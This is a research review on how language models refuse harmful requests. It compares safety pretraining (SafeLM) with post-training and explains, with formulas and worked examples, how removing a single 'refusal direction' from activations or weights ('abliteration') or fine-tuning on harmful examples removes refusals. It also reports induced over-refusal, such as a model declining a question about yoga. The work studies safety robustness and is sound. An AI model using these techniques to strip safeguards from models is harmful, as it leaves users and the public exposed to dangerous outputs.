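# Internal signatures of robust and removable refusal in language models

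## Refusal, safety pretraining and what can be measured inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. The model refuses when it declines a request, such as one for instructions on building a bomb. Researchers measure refusal as the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. A judge, usually a second language model, judges whether each response complies. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can also give an irrelevant or garbled answer.

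Refusal is of particular practical interest in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the weights). Anyone who downloads the weights can change them, or change the intermediate results the network computes as it runs. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that removing a single direction from those intermediate results largely stops chat models from refusing. Those models had learned to refuse late in training. The result leaves open whether a model trained on safety material much earlier would lose its refusals as easily.

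### How models usually learn to refuse

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on hundreds of billions of tokens or more, mostly web text. The resulting base model continues documents but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. They often add a second step, such as direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better of two answers to the same prompt relative to the worse one.

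In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. They then used 2.15 million conversations for supervised fine-tuning, including 150,000 about safety. These conversations came to about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining data. The preference step used 270,000 pairs, including 26,000 about safety.

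Critics suspect that refusal learned this way is shallow. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue that a model keeps the harmful material it absorbed during pretraining, and that post-training only redirects or suppresses the behaviour. For their main evidence, they took safety-trained models, trained them a little further on GSM8K, a harmless set of school mathematics problems, and then tested them again with harmful requests. The conventionally pretrained model now complied with 38.8% of the requests, although it had complied with few before the extra training.

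### The recipe of Maini and colleagues

Safety pretraining puts safety-related text into the pretraining data. Maini and colleagues used it to train SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same architecture as SmolLM2, a small open model. The model card for the published base version, locuslab's *safelm 1.7b*, lists a training budget of 600 billion tokens.

The first step of the recipe is to score text for harmful content. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, rated a sample of web pages from 0 (fit for any audience) to 5 (hate speech, violent threats, instructions for illegal acts). To rate text at the scale of a pretraining corpus, the group then used two cheaper classifiers, a 7-billion-parameter language model given the same scoring instructions and a small text-embedding model that they had fine-tuned on rated examples. Each text received the higher of the two scores, which catches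 more unsafe text but also flags some harmless text.

Text with a score of 0 could stay unchanged. Llama 3.1-8B, an open model, rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3, keeping the facts and adding context and warnings, in formats such as a podcast script, a textbook chapter or a talk by a teacher. In one example from the paper, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewritten corpus contains about 100 billion tokens.

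The group used a language model to convert each text with a score of 4 or 5 into a refusal dialogue, in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines, gives a reason and, where it can, suggests an alternative. For variety, the group replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher. It then turned the dialogues into the moral-education data, which are short web articles, written in the third person, on the ethics of each case.

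The last ingredient is the safety tag, a special token that marks harmful text. The group inserted it at random positions in each unsafe passage, amounting to 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text, so the model learned to predict the tag in harmful text. A modified decoding procedure called SafeBeam uses these predictions. It keeps several candidate continuations, computes the probability that the tag comes next in each, and discards the half with the highest probabilities.

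Maini and colleagues added the ingredients step by step to see what each contributed, and measured attack success after the extra round of mathematics training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% |
| Only text with score 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
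| With safety tags added | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. In their results, adding moral education produced a gain of 5.1 points, less than the refusal dialogues (8.5) or the rewriting (10.2), although they credit it with the largest gain. The steps were cumulative, so these results don't show the effect of any one ingredient by itself.

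The bottom row is harder to interpret than the others because some of the last drop may come from the decoding procedure rather than the weights. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, point out that tagging is much less effective without SafeBeam, and that the randomly placed tags can come before the harmful content they are supposed to mark. The role of decoding matters for an open model because whoever runs it chooses how to decode. The abstract of the conference version by Maini and colleagues nonetheless presents the full drop, from 38.8% to 8.4%, as the main result.

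### Two possible sources of one refusal

SafeLM also went through ordinary post-training. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned every model in the comparison, including the one pretrained on raw web data, on general conversations and two safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Models with tags in their pretraining data were trained on tagged examples again at this stage. A refusal from the finished chat model may therefore come from pretraining, post-training or both, and the model's output does not show which.

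The base model offers a partial check, since it has had no instruction tuning. On their project page, Maini and colleagues describe SafeLM as "natively safe before any RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training). They gave base models the openings of harmful texts to complete. The attack success rate was 44% for the ordinary base model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. This is good evidence that pretraining changed the behaviour, but weaker evidence about refusal, because a base model that continues the text harmlessly without refusing also counts as safe.

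*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) found that some newer base models already refuse many direct harmful requests, although Arditi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that base models do not. Current pretraining data may contain safety examples even when the model isn't described as safety-pretrained. If so, a safety-pretrained model and an ordinary base model differ only in how much safety data they saw, unless the experimenters control both corpora, as Maini and colleagues did.

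### Vectors, probes and weight differences

Telling the two sources apart means looking inside the network. All the models here are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. The residual stream is the running vector, or list of numbers, at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update at layer *l* as

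*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ + MLPₗ

where the attention term brings in information from earlier tokens and the MLP term comes from a small network that works on each position by itself. If the vector is (4, −2) and the next layer adds (1, 2), the result is (5, 0). Real models use vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

A direction is a vector *v* of length 1 in that space, and the dot product *h* · *v* gives the amount of *v* that *h* contains. With *h* = (5, 0) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the amount is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Subtracting it gives *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* = (3.2, −2.4), which contains none of *v*. Directional ablation does this subtraction while the model runs. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from −1 to 1. It is the dot product divided by both lengths, here 3/(5 × 1) = 0.6. To find a direction for a property, researchers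 commonly average the residual stream over prompts that have the property and over prompts that lack it, and take the difference between the two means.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights fitted to separate two classes. With weights (1, −1), the vector (5, 0) scores 5 and the vector (1, 3) scores −2, so a threshold at 0 separates them. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) fit such probes to final-layer activations to measure how cleanly models separate safe from unsafe web text, depending on when safety data enters pretraining.

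Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it would not change if training lowered every score by the same amount, though a fixed threshold might then miss every harmful prompt.

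A weight difference, ΔW, is a model's later weights minus its earlier weights. If a small matrix goes from rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) to rows (1, 2.1) and (3, 4.2), then ΔW has rows (0, 0.1) and (0, 0.2). This change is small, and it is also simple, since the second row is twice the first. Such a matrix has rank one. LoRA, a popular lightweight form of fine-tuning, keeps the rank of ΔW low. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the adapted weight as W₀ + (α/r)BA, where W₀ is the original weight, B and A are thin trainable matrices, and α is a scaling constant. ΔW then has rank at most r, however long the training runs.

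### What "robust" and "removable" mean

"Robust" and "removable" have a testable meaning only relative to an intervention and a budget. To test refusal, researchers measure the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful prompts, apply the intervention at a stated strength, and measure again on the same prompts. Refusal is removable under that intervention and budget if the rate collapses while the model otherwise keeps working, and robust if the rate stays close to its starting value. For direction removal, the budget is the number of directions and the layers where they are subtracted. For weight editing, it is the size and rank of the permitted change. For fine-tuning, it is the number and content of the examples and the number of training steps.

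A model can be robust in one of these senses and fragile in another. In independent tests, Li and colleagues found that SafeLM refused nearly all direct harmful requests. When they fine-tuned it on harmful examples, the attack success rate rose above 75%. SafeBeam lowered the rate, but it stayed above 60%. This is consistent with the original finding that SafeLM withstands a round of fine-tuning on mathematics, because fine-tuning on harmful examples is a much harsher intervention.

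The results of Li and colleagues' own method depend heavily on the test conditions. The method inserts a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after every segment of pretraining text, so that the model learns to check what it has just written. Under harmful fine-tuning, the resulting model had an attack success rate of 7.0%, but that test assumed a company that controls its own fine-tuning service. Li and colleagues mixed a few safety examples into the user's data and adjusted the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each user message, to trigger the check. Nobody can enforce these two protections on downloaded weights, and without them the attack success rate was 79.5%. Even under benign fine-tuning, it rose from 0 to 20.75%.

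### Recognition, refusal and knowledge

A falling refusal rate can have more than one cause. To refuse a harmful request for the right reason, a model has to recognize that the request is harmful and then turn that recognition into a refusal. Whether the model knows the harmful content is a separate question. Experiments have separated each of these three things from the other two.

Zhao and colleagues separated recognition of harm from refusal in three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They examined the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template text that follows it. Prompts clustered by whether they were harmful at the first position, even when the model accepted them, and by whether the model refused at the second. The difference between the clusters' mean activations gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and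 a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

The causal test added a question to each prompt, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless prompts changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", which suggests that the model now represented the prompt as harmful. Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". These different effects suggest that the two directions represent different things.

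Harmful and benign requests can also remain distinguishable in a model's activations after the model stops refusing. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful instruction–response pairs each, after which the attack success rate on a set of cybersecurity requests was between 97% and 98.5%. Probes on the late layers still separated harmful from benign requests with an AUROC above 0.97. As the paper acknowledges, these probes were newly fitted to the fine-tuned models, so the result shows that the information is still available somewhere in the activations, but not that the original safety mechanism is intact.

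The opposite failure is refusal without recognition, where a model refuses a harmless question because of its wording. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example of asking where one can shoot a good photo. They found that refusal statements in the training answers make models rely on such superficial cues. Training on only the reasons for refusing reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level.

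A model can seem to refuse harmful requests when it lacks the knowledge to answer them. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model with no safety tuning for Hausa refused 100% of harmful Hausa prompts. A judge rated 96.2% of these refusals as low in quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of benign prompts. Its Hausa was too poor for it to write much that was harmful. An intervention that damages a model badly enough could produce the same results, so the operational test has to check that the model still works.

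Removing harmful knowledge from the pretraining data does not guarantee that a model cannot produce it. Li and colleagues tested this in an artificial world of compounds and health outcomes, with models of 135 million parameters. Some training sentences went from a compound to its effect, others from an effect to a compound that causes it, and only the backward sentences about dangerous effects counted as harmful. After all the harmful sentences were deleted, the model could still produce such answers 30.6% of the time when the attacker supplied the opening of the reply, and 43.2% of the time after benign fine-tuning, presumably because it had learned to reverse the facts it did see. Deleting every mention of a dangerous effect brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The setting is simplified, and it is unclear how often real models reconstruct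 dangerous knowledge in this way.

### The hypothesis

In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) conjecture that how well safety survives internal edits depends on how it is distributed in the network. If safety training mostly teaches a style of refusing, harmful prompts may line up along one direction, and removing that direction removes the refusal. If filtering, rewriting and tagging the pretraining data spread safety cues over many features, a single edit should leave most of them in place. They tested this on SafeLM's intermediate checkpoints, which Maini and colleagues had released with different combinations of safety pretraining methods.

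Maini and colleagues propose a related idea, the "Outer Onion Hypothesis", in which post-training can remove risks near the surface of a model's behaviour, but risks absorbed early in pretraining sit in the core and are much harder to remove. The hypothesis relevant here applies their claim about harmful material to safety instead. Safety learned throughout pretraining would be spread over more of the network and hard to remove for the same reason.

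Tice and colleagues provide some indirect support. They added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data, making up about 1% of it, and gave all their models identical post-training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with these documents chose the misaligned option in 9% of test dilemmas, against 34% for the model trained without them. So a disposition from pretraining can last through post-training. But the test used two-option questions about how an AI should act and included no harmful requests to refuse, and the researchers did not try to remove anything from inside the model.

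However, Arditi and colleagues conclude that post-training uses an existing refusal direction rather than building one from scratch. They ran ordinary base models on harmful and harmless prompts and compared the activations with the refusal direction of the matching chat models. The similarity was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. Safety pretraining might only strengthen this direction, in which case removing it could work just as well as before.

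The hypothesis combines two claims, that safety pretraining spreads safety over more of the network and that spread-out safety is harder to remove. The second does not follow from the first, because many layers could write their safety signal along one shared direction, and subtracting that direction at every layer would then erase the whole signal. Conversely, refusal that survives an attempt to remove it need not be spread out. A safety-pretrained model was trained on far more refusals than its baseline, so it could have a stronger signal along a single direction, and enough of that signal could remain after a partial subtraction for the model to keep refusing.

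## Removing one direction from post-trained chat models

Arditi and colleagues began their work in the winter 2023–24 round of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program. They previewed it in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and released the paper in June 2024. Other researchers had already shown that fine-tuning or adversarial prompts could stop a chat model from refusing. Arditi and colleagues made a much smaller change, removing one vector from the residual stream, and got the same effect in all 13 chat models they tried. This result is the baseline for later tests on safety-pretrained models.

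### Finding the direction

To find the refusal direction, the researchers compare harmful prompts with harmless ones. They record the residual stream at the same layer and token position for every prompt, before the model has written any of its answer, and take the difference between the two means:

*r* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)

The difference-in-means vector *r* is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean activation on harmless ones. Dividing it by its length gives the unit vector *r̂* = *r*/‖*r*‖, which has the same direction and length 1. Suppose the harmful mean is (4, 5, 1) and the harmless mean is (1, 1, 1). Then *r* = (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, and *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third entry is zero because the two means are equal there. Features common to both sets of prompts, such as the chat format, largely cancel out in the same way.

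Subtraction does not remove everything unwanted from *r*. In a chat model that refuses reliably, the harmful prompts are also the refused prompts, so *r* can contain both the model's recognition of harm and its preparation to refuse, which Zhao and colleagues later separated. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a functional name, allowing that the vector might represent something like harm or danger, or nothing with a simple meaning.

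Each layer and token position gives a slightly different vector, so Arditi and colleagues computed many candidates for each model, tested them on held-out prompts, and kept the one that controlled refusal best while disturbing harmless answers little. They found at least one such vector in every model they examined. This does not show that a difference in means taken from any part of the network would work.

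### Subtracting it from activations

Directional ablation replaces each residual-stream vector *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*r̂* · *h*)*r̂*

For *h* = (3, 1, 2) and the *r̂* above, the component along *r̂* is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves *h*′ = (1.44, −1.08, 2), which has no component along *r̂*.

Arditi and colleagues ablate the same direction, *r̂*, at every token position and after every update to the residual stream. If they subtracted it only once, the next layer could write it back. Repeating the ablation prevents the model from carrying any amount of *r̂* from one component to the next.

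The opposite intervention, addition, is simpler. The researchers add the whole vector *r* to the stream at the layer where they found it, so *h* becomes *h* + *r*. With the numbers above, (3, 1, 2) becomes (6, 5, 2), and its component along *r̂* rises from 2.6 to 7.6. Addition moves the average harmless activation to the average harmful one.

### Subtracting it from weights

Arditi and colleagues also show that a permanent change to the weights has the same effect as ablation. Some of a transformer's matrices write to the residual stream, meaning that their output is added to it. For each such matrix *W*, weight orthogonalization substitutes

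*W*′ = *W* − *r̂r̂*ᵀ*W*

Here *r̂*ᵀ is *r̂* laid out as a row, so *r̂*ᵀ*W* lists how much of *r̂* each column of *W* contains, and the formula subtracts that amount from each column. Whatever input *x* arrives, the output has no component along *r̂*:

*r̂*ᵀ*W*′*x* = *r̂*ᵀ*Wx* − (*r̂*ᵀ*r̂*)*r̂*ᵀ*Wx* = 0

The last step holds because *r̂* has length 1, so *r̂*ᵀ*r̂* = 1. If the original matrix outputs (3, 1, 2) for some input, the edited matrix outputs (1.44, −1.08, 2), which is the same vector that ablation would leave.

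We still need to show that the two procedures agree over the whole network. Let *P* be the operation that subtracts the component along *r̂*, so that *W*′*x* = *P*(*Wx*). The stream begins as the vector *e* that the embedding matrix assigns to a token. Ablation turns *e* into *Pe*, and an edited embedding matrix produces *Pe* directly, so the two models start with the same vector.

Now suppose the two models still agree at some later point, where both have the same stream *x* with no component along *r̂*. The next attention or MLP component receives the same *x* in both models, so its internal calculation is the same. In the ablated model, it adds an update *u* and the subtraction follows, which gives *P*(*x* + *u*) = *x* + *Pu* because *Px* = *x*. In the edited model, it writes *Pu* directly, which also gives *x* + *Pu*. The models therefore agree after this component and, by the same argument,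 after every later one.

The argument fails if the embedding matrix is not edited. A token whose embedding contains 0.5 units of *r̂* would add that amount to the stream at the start, and it would remain to the end because no edited component can write along *r̂* to cancel it. If a component also adds a constant vector, called a bias, the bias must be edited in the same way. The proof also assumes that the edited matrix is the last step before the addition to the stream, which is not true of every architecture.

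Each edit changes its matrix by −*r̂*(*r̂*ᵀ*W*), which has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with two writing matrices each, so the full edit changes 65 matrices, including the embedding. Unlike ablation, the edit requires no intervention while the model runs. Anyone can copy and share the edited weights like those of any other model, and users commonly call the result an "abliterated" model.

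### What happened in the 13 models

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested removal on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They report a refusal score, the share of responses containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and a safety score, the share that a separate model classified as harmless. Ablation sharply lowered both scores in every model.

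Adding the direction made the models refuse most of 100 harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that the information could be harmful, and warned of serious injuries.

Arditi and colleagues compared ablation on Llama 3 8B with the older approach of fine-tuning the model on harmful requests and compliant answers. They also measured language-modelling loss on The Pile, a large collection of general text. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a damaged model has a higher loss.

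| Llama 3 8B | Refusal score | Loss on The Pile | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.95 | 2.348 | – |
| Directional ablation | 0.01 | 2.362 | +0.014 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00 | 2.382 | +0.034 |

An increase of 0.014 in loss means that the probability of the correct next token fell by about 1.4% on (geometric) average. Fine-tuning lowered it by about 3.3%. Both drops are small, so general damage severe enough to leave this model unable to answer does not explain why it stopped refusing. The difference between the two methods is too small to support a strong conclusion, and it depends on the text. On a collection of instructions with answers, the loss fell from 1.912 to 1.626 after fine-tuning and rose slightly after ablation. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the loss fell because the fine-tuning data resembled that collection.

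Subtracting a fixed multiple of *r* instead of the measured component eliminated refusals just as completely, but it raised the loss on The Pile by 0.121, to 2.469. This method subtracts the same amount from all text. If ordinary text has a component of 0.5 along *r̂*, ablation removes only that 0.5, whereas subtracting 5 leaves −4.5, a value the model may rarely have encountered in training.

Benchmarks of ability gave similar results. The orthogonalized Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 79.9% for the original. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored 59.5% against 61.8%, and all the edited models did worse on this test than their originals. Arditi and colleagues note that some of its questions, such as those about conspiracy theories, are close to topics that models refuse. A drop in performance confined to such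 questions would barely change an average over general text.

The result also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. On HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, the orthogonalized Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of requests without a system prompt, but with only 22.6% when given its default one, which tells the model at length to be safe. The difference was much smaller for the Qwen models. One plausible explanation is that the edited Llama 2 could still follow a written instruction to decline, even though it no longer declined by default. An operational test therefore has to include the system prompt in its stated conditions.

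### Does the edit remove only refusal?

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) provides a more specific test by comparing the same questions in two formats. It uses WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and open-ended versions of those questions without the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B often refused the open-ended versions but almost never refused the multiple-choice ones. It picked the right letter about as often on questions it usually refused in open-ended form as on questions it never refused, so it was withholding knowledge it had.

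They then removed a refusal direction, computed as the difference in means between refused and answered prompts. On the multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter stayed essentially the same. On the open-ended questions that the model usually refused, the probability of a refusal fell. They measured refusal by the probability that the answer begins with "I", as in "I cannot". This is cruder than judging whole answers, but it is a good proxy for this model, since 99.5% of its refusals and only 1.7% of its other answers began with "I".

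Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that the direction carries a safety signal and not the content of the answer. Their test is less demanding than it looks, because the multiple-choice activations contained little of the direction to remove. Those activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.035 to the refusal direction, close to the 0.03 measured for benign prompts. The open-ended versions of the same questions reached 0.11 to 0.12, and plainly harmful prompts reached 0.34. Removing the direction could therefore hardly have changed the answer letters, whatever it encodes. A harder test would be to remove it while the model answers open-ended questions and then check whether the answers are correct.

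The specificity result also rests on one model. Epifantsev and colleagues examined a second, Qwen3 8B, but treat that evidence as only suggestive because the similarities all clustered near zero and the model had refused few questions (40 that it answered correctly in multiple-choice form and 27 that it got wrong).

### What removal and addition establish

If removing the direction stops a model from refusing certain prompts, the model needed the direction to refuse those prompts. If adding the direction on harmless prompts makes the model refuse them, the direction is enough to cause refusal in a model that is otherwise working normally. A probe cannot establish either claim, because it can detect a signal that the model never uses.

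Arditi and colleagues found both effects in their models, but one can occur without the other. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) applied both interventions to three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and the fully post-trained Instruct model. For each version, they used the direction computed from its own activations. Each score is the share of 100 prompts for which the response opened with a refusal phrase.

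| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful prompts refused, before and after removal | Harmless prompts refused, before and after addition |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.01 → 0.59 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.99 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 1.00 |
| Instruct | 0.98 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 1.00 |

The Instruct model behaves as Arditi and colleagues would predict. In the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning, adding the direction made the model refuse every harmless prompt, but removing it left the model refusing 79% of the harmful ones, so the direction was sufficient for refusal but mostly unnecessary. The model may have had another way to produce refusals, or the search for the best candidate vector may have missed a better one. Supervised fine-tuning alone can't explain the result, since some of the models that lost their refusals in the 2024 experiments had no preference training either.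 However, in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) find that the training method, and not only the data, changes how a model computes refusal. They compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written safety reasoning, and preference optimization in three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters.

Attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and MLPs in many layers can all write along the same direction, so even when both interventions work perfectly, they do not show that the model stores refusal in one place.

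An edit that breaks any one link between recognizing harm and declining the request stops refusal but leaves the other links intact. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful examples until it accepted harmful requests, then computed a new difference in means from the fine-tuned model's activations. Adding that vector still made the model refuse most held-out harmless instructions, though the effect weakened slightly with more fine-tuning. The later layers could therefore still turn the direction into a refusal. A model can score 0.00 on refusal after fine-tuning, as Llama 3 8B did, and still have much of the mechanism for refusing.

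Steering a chat model towards a compliant persona can also suppress refusal, as *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) shows. The researchers computed a refusal direction by the method of Arditi and colleagues, along with directions for the persona that the model adopts towards the user. After steering the persona, they could restore refusal by adding the refusal direction in the late layers or by removing the persona's contribution there, but not by adding the refusal direction at an earlier layer. The better explanation, which the paper also gives, is that several directions interact to produce the behaviour, so an edit that stops refusal does not by itself show where refusal is stored. In a separate dispute over whether refusal itself needs more than one direction, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that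 it does.

Epifantsev and colleagues found a similar competition without intervening on the refusal direction. On questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually refuses, an instruction to reply with a single letter lowered the probability of refusal from about 0.5 to about 0.05. When they switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to producing an answer letter, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of refusal rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The increase in refusal was small and did not occur in Qwen3 8B, but it shows that computing an answer can suppress refusal in Llama.

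Arditi and colleagues also found some evidence that the direction matters when the model has not been edited. They gave Qwen 1.8B a harmful request followed by an adversarial suffix, a string of text that an optimization procedure had chosen to make the model comply. The model stopped refusing, and its activations contained about as little of the refusal direction as they do for harmless requests. A random suffix of the same length did not have this effect. With the adversarial suffix, the attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The analysis covers one small model and one suffix, so it does not show that jailbreaks in general work this way.

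### What base models already contain

Arditi and colleagues found that harmful prompts already activate the chat model's refusal direction in base models. This is evidence against the idea that post-training builds refusal from nothing, but they did not intervene on the base models, so the finding cannot show how much of the chat model's refusal mechanism is already there. Since the direction may represent harm as well as refusal, a base model may only have learned to tell harmful text from harmless text, a distinction that would be useful to any model trained on a large part of the web. Post-training would then still have to build the link from recognizing harm to refusing.

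For Llama 3.1 8B, figures from Du and colleagues suggest that part of that link exists before post-training too. The base model already opened its response with a refusal phrase on 21% of harmful prompts. Adding its own difference-in-means vector raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%, so the base model could already turn that vector into refusals. Removing the vector only lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 21% to 17%, so the base model didn't depend on this direction to refuse.

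Du and colleagues nevertheless conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. The vector they computed from the base model had very low cosine similarity to the vectors from the two post-trained versions, and removing it from the Instruct model barely affected refusal. The 2024 study measured something different, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. It measured how much of the chat model's direction appears in the base model, while Du and colleagues tested whether the base model's own difference in means points the same way.

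Both findings can be true at once. Suppose the chat model's direction is (1, 0), and that in the base model harmful prompts average (2, 10) and harmless ones (0, 1). Harmful prompts then average 2 units along the chat direction and harmless ones average 0, as Arditi and colleagues would expect. But the base model's own difference in means is (2, 9), whose cosine similarity to (1, 0) is only about 0.2. The chat direction is a minor part of a larger difference that mostly concerns something else, and post-training would have made refusal depend on that minor part. It is unknown whether this happened in real models, because the two groups worked largely with different models and neither made the other's measurement.

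Post-training therefore strengthens refusal a great deal rather than creating it from nothing. In Du and colleagues' tests, it raised refusal of harmful prompts from 21% to 98%, and one direction became necessary for refusal only after full post-training. The base model also affects which prompts the post-trained model fails to refuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety post-training to base models that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining. The prompts these models failed to refuse matched less closely (a correlation of 0.811) than those for two post-trained copies of one base model (0.984).

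None of these experiments can show where in the pretraining data the direction comes from. A base model might learn it from ordinary writing about crime and danger, or from earlier chatbots' refusals on the web. Developers rarely publish the full pretraining corpus of models like these, so researchers can't easily trace the direction to its source. SafeLM's checkpoints allow a more controlled comparison because they differ in known safety ingredients.

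## The same removal in safety-pretrained models

Agnihotri and colleagues ran the most direct published test of whether safety pretraining protects refusal from direction removal. They took six of the SafeLM checkpoints that Maini and colleagues released and compared how often each refused before and after an edit to its activations. The checkpoint trained with the full safety-pretraining recipe lost the fewest refusals, which they take as support for their conjecture that safety spread over many features is harder to remove.

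The experiment gives some evidence that the ingredients matter, but it doesn't show why. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) report a competing result. They removed the refusal direction from larger models that had a different kind of safety pretraining, and all of the models lost their resistance to harmful requests.

### How the comparison worked

Agnihotri and colleagues tested the six checkpoints alongside four open chat models: SmolLM2 1.7B (the ordinary model with the same architecture as the checkpoints), GLM-4 9B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B. They also tested an edited version of each, making 20 systems in total. The edit changed activations while the model ran and left the stored weights unchanged. Every system received the same 100 prompts, 50 harmful and 50 harmless.

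ChatGPT-5 judged all 2,000 responses. Its instructions counted a soft redirection, such as advice to talk to a trusted person, as a refusal, and any attempt to fulfil the request, even a partial one, as a non-refusal. The judge did not rate harmfulness. This matters especially for these checkpoints because the rewritten pretraining text trains a model to discuss dangerous subjects with context and warnings. If an edited model answered a question about a poison by describing its history and some first aid, the judge would record a lost refusal even though the answer would not help anyone use the poison to cause harm.

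To check the judge, two people labelled the responses of all 20 systems to ten of the prompts. They agreed on 195 of 200. ChatGPT-5's refusal counts correlated with theirs at about 0.98, against 0.79 for GLM-4 and 0.75 for a rule that searches for stock phrases. This is a lenient test because it compares counts for each model, and a judge could match the human count while marking the wrong responses as refusals. Still, ChatGPT-5 looks like a sensible choice given the alternatives. When SmolLM2 and GLM-4 judged responses from their own families, they labelled nearly all the responses to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 marked as compliance.

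### Which checkpoints kept refusing

Agnihotri and colleagues present the counts for each system in charts and describe the changes in words.

| System | Safety ingredients in pretraining | Refusal of harmful prompts after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | None | Fell |
| Score 0 | Filtering | Fell |
| Score 0 + rewriting | Filtering, rewriting | Highest of the variants before the edit, then many refusals lost |
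| Score 0 + rewriting + refusals | Filtering, rewriting, refusal dialogues | Smaller effect |
| Score 0 + rewriting + tags | Filtering, rewriting, safety tags | Stayed high, small change |
| Full recipe | Filtering, rewriting, refusal dialogues, safety tags | Stayed high, smallest change of the six |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Ordinary model | Fell sharply |
| GLM-4 9B | Ordinary model | Fell |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary model | Largest fall among the open models |
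| Qwen3 14B | Ordinary model | No loss |

An "ordinary model" here is one that its developers do not present as safety-pretrained. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low before and after the edit.

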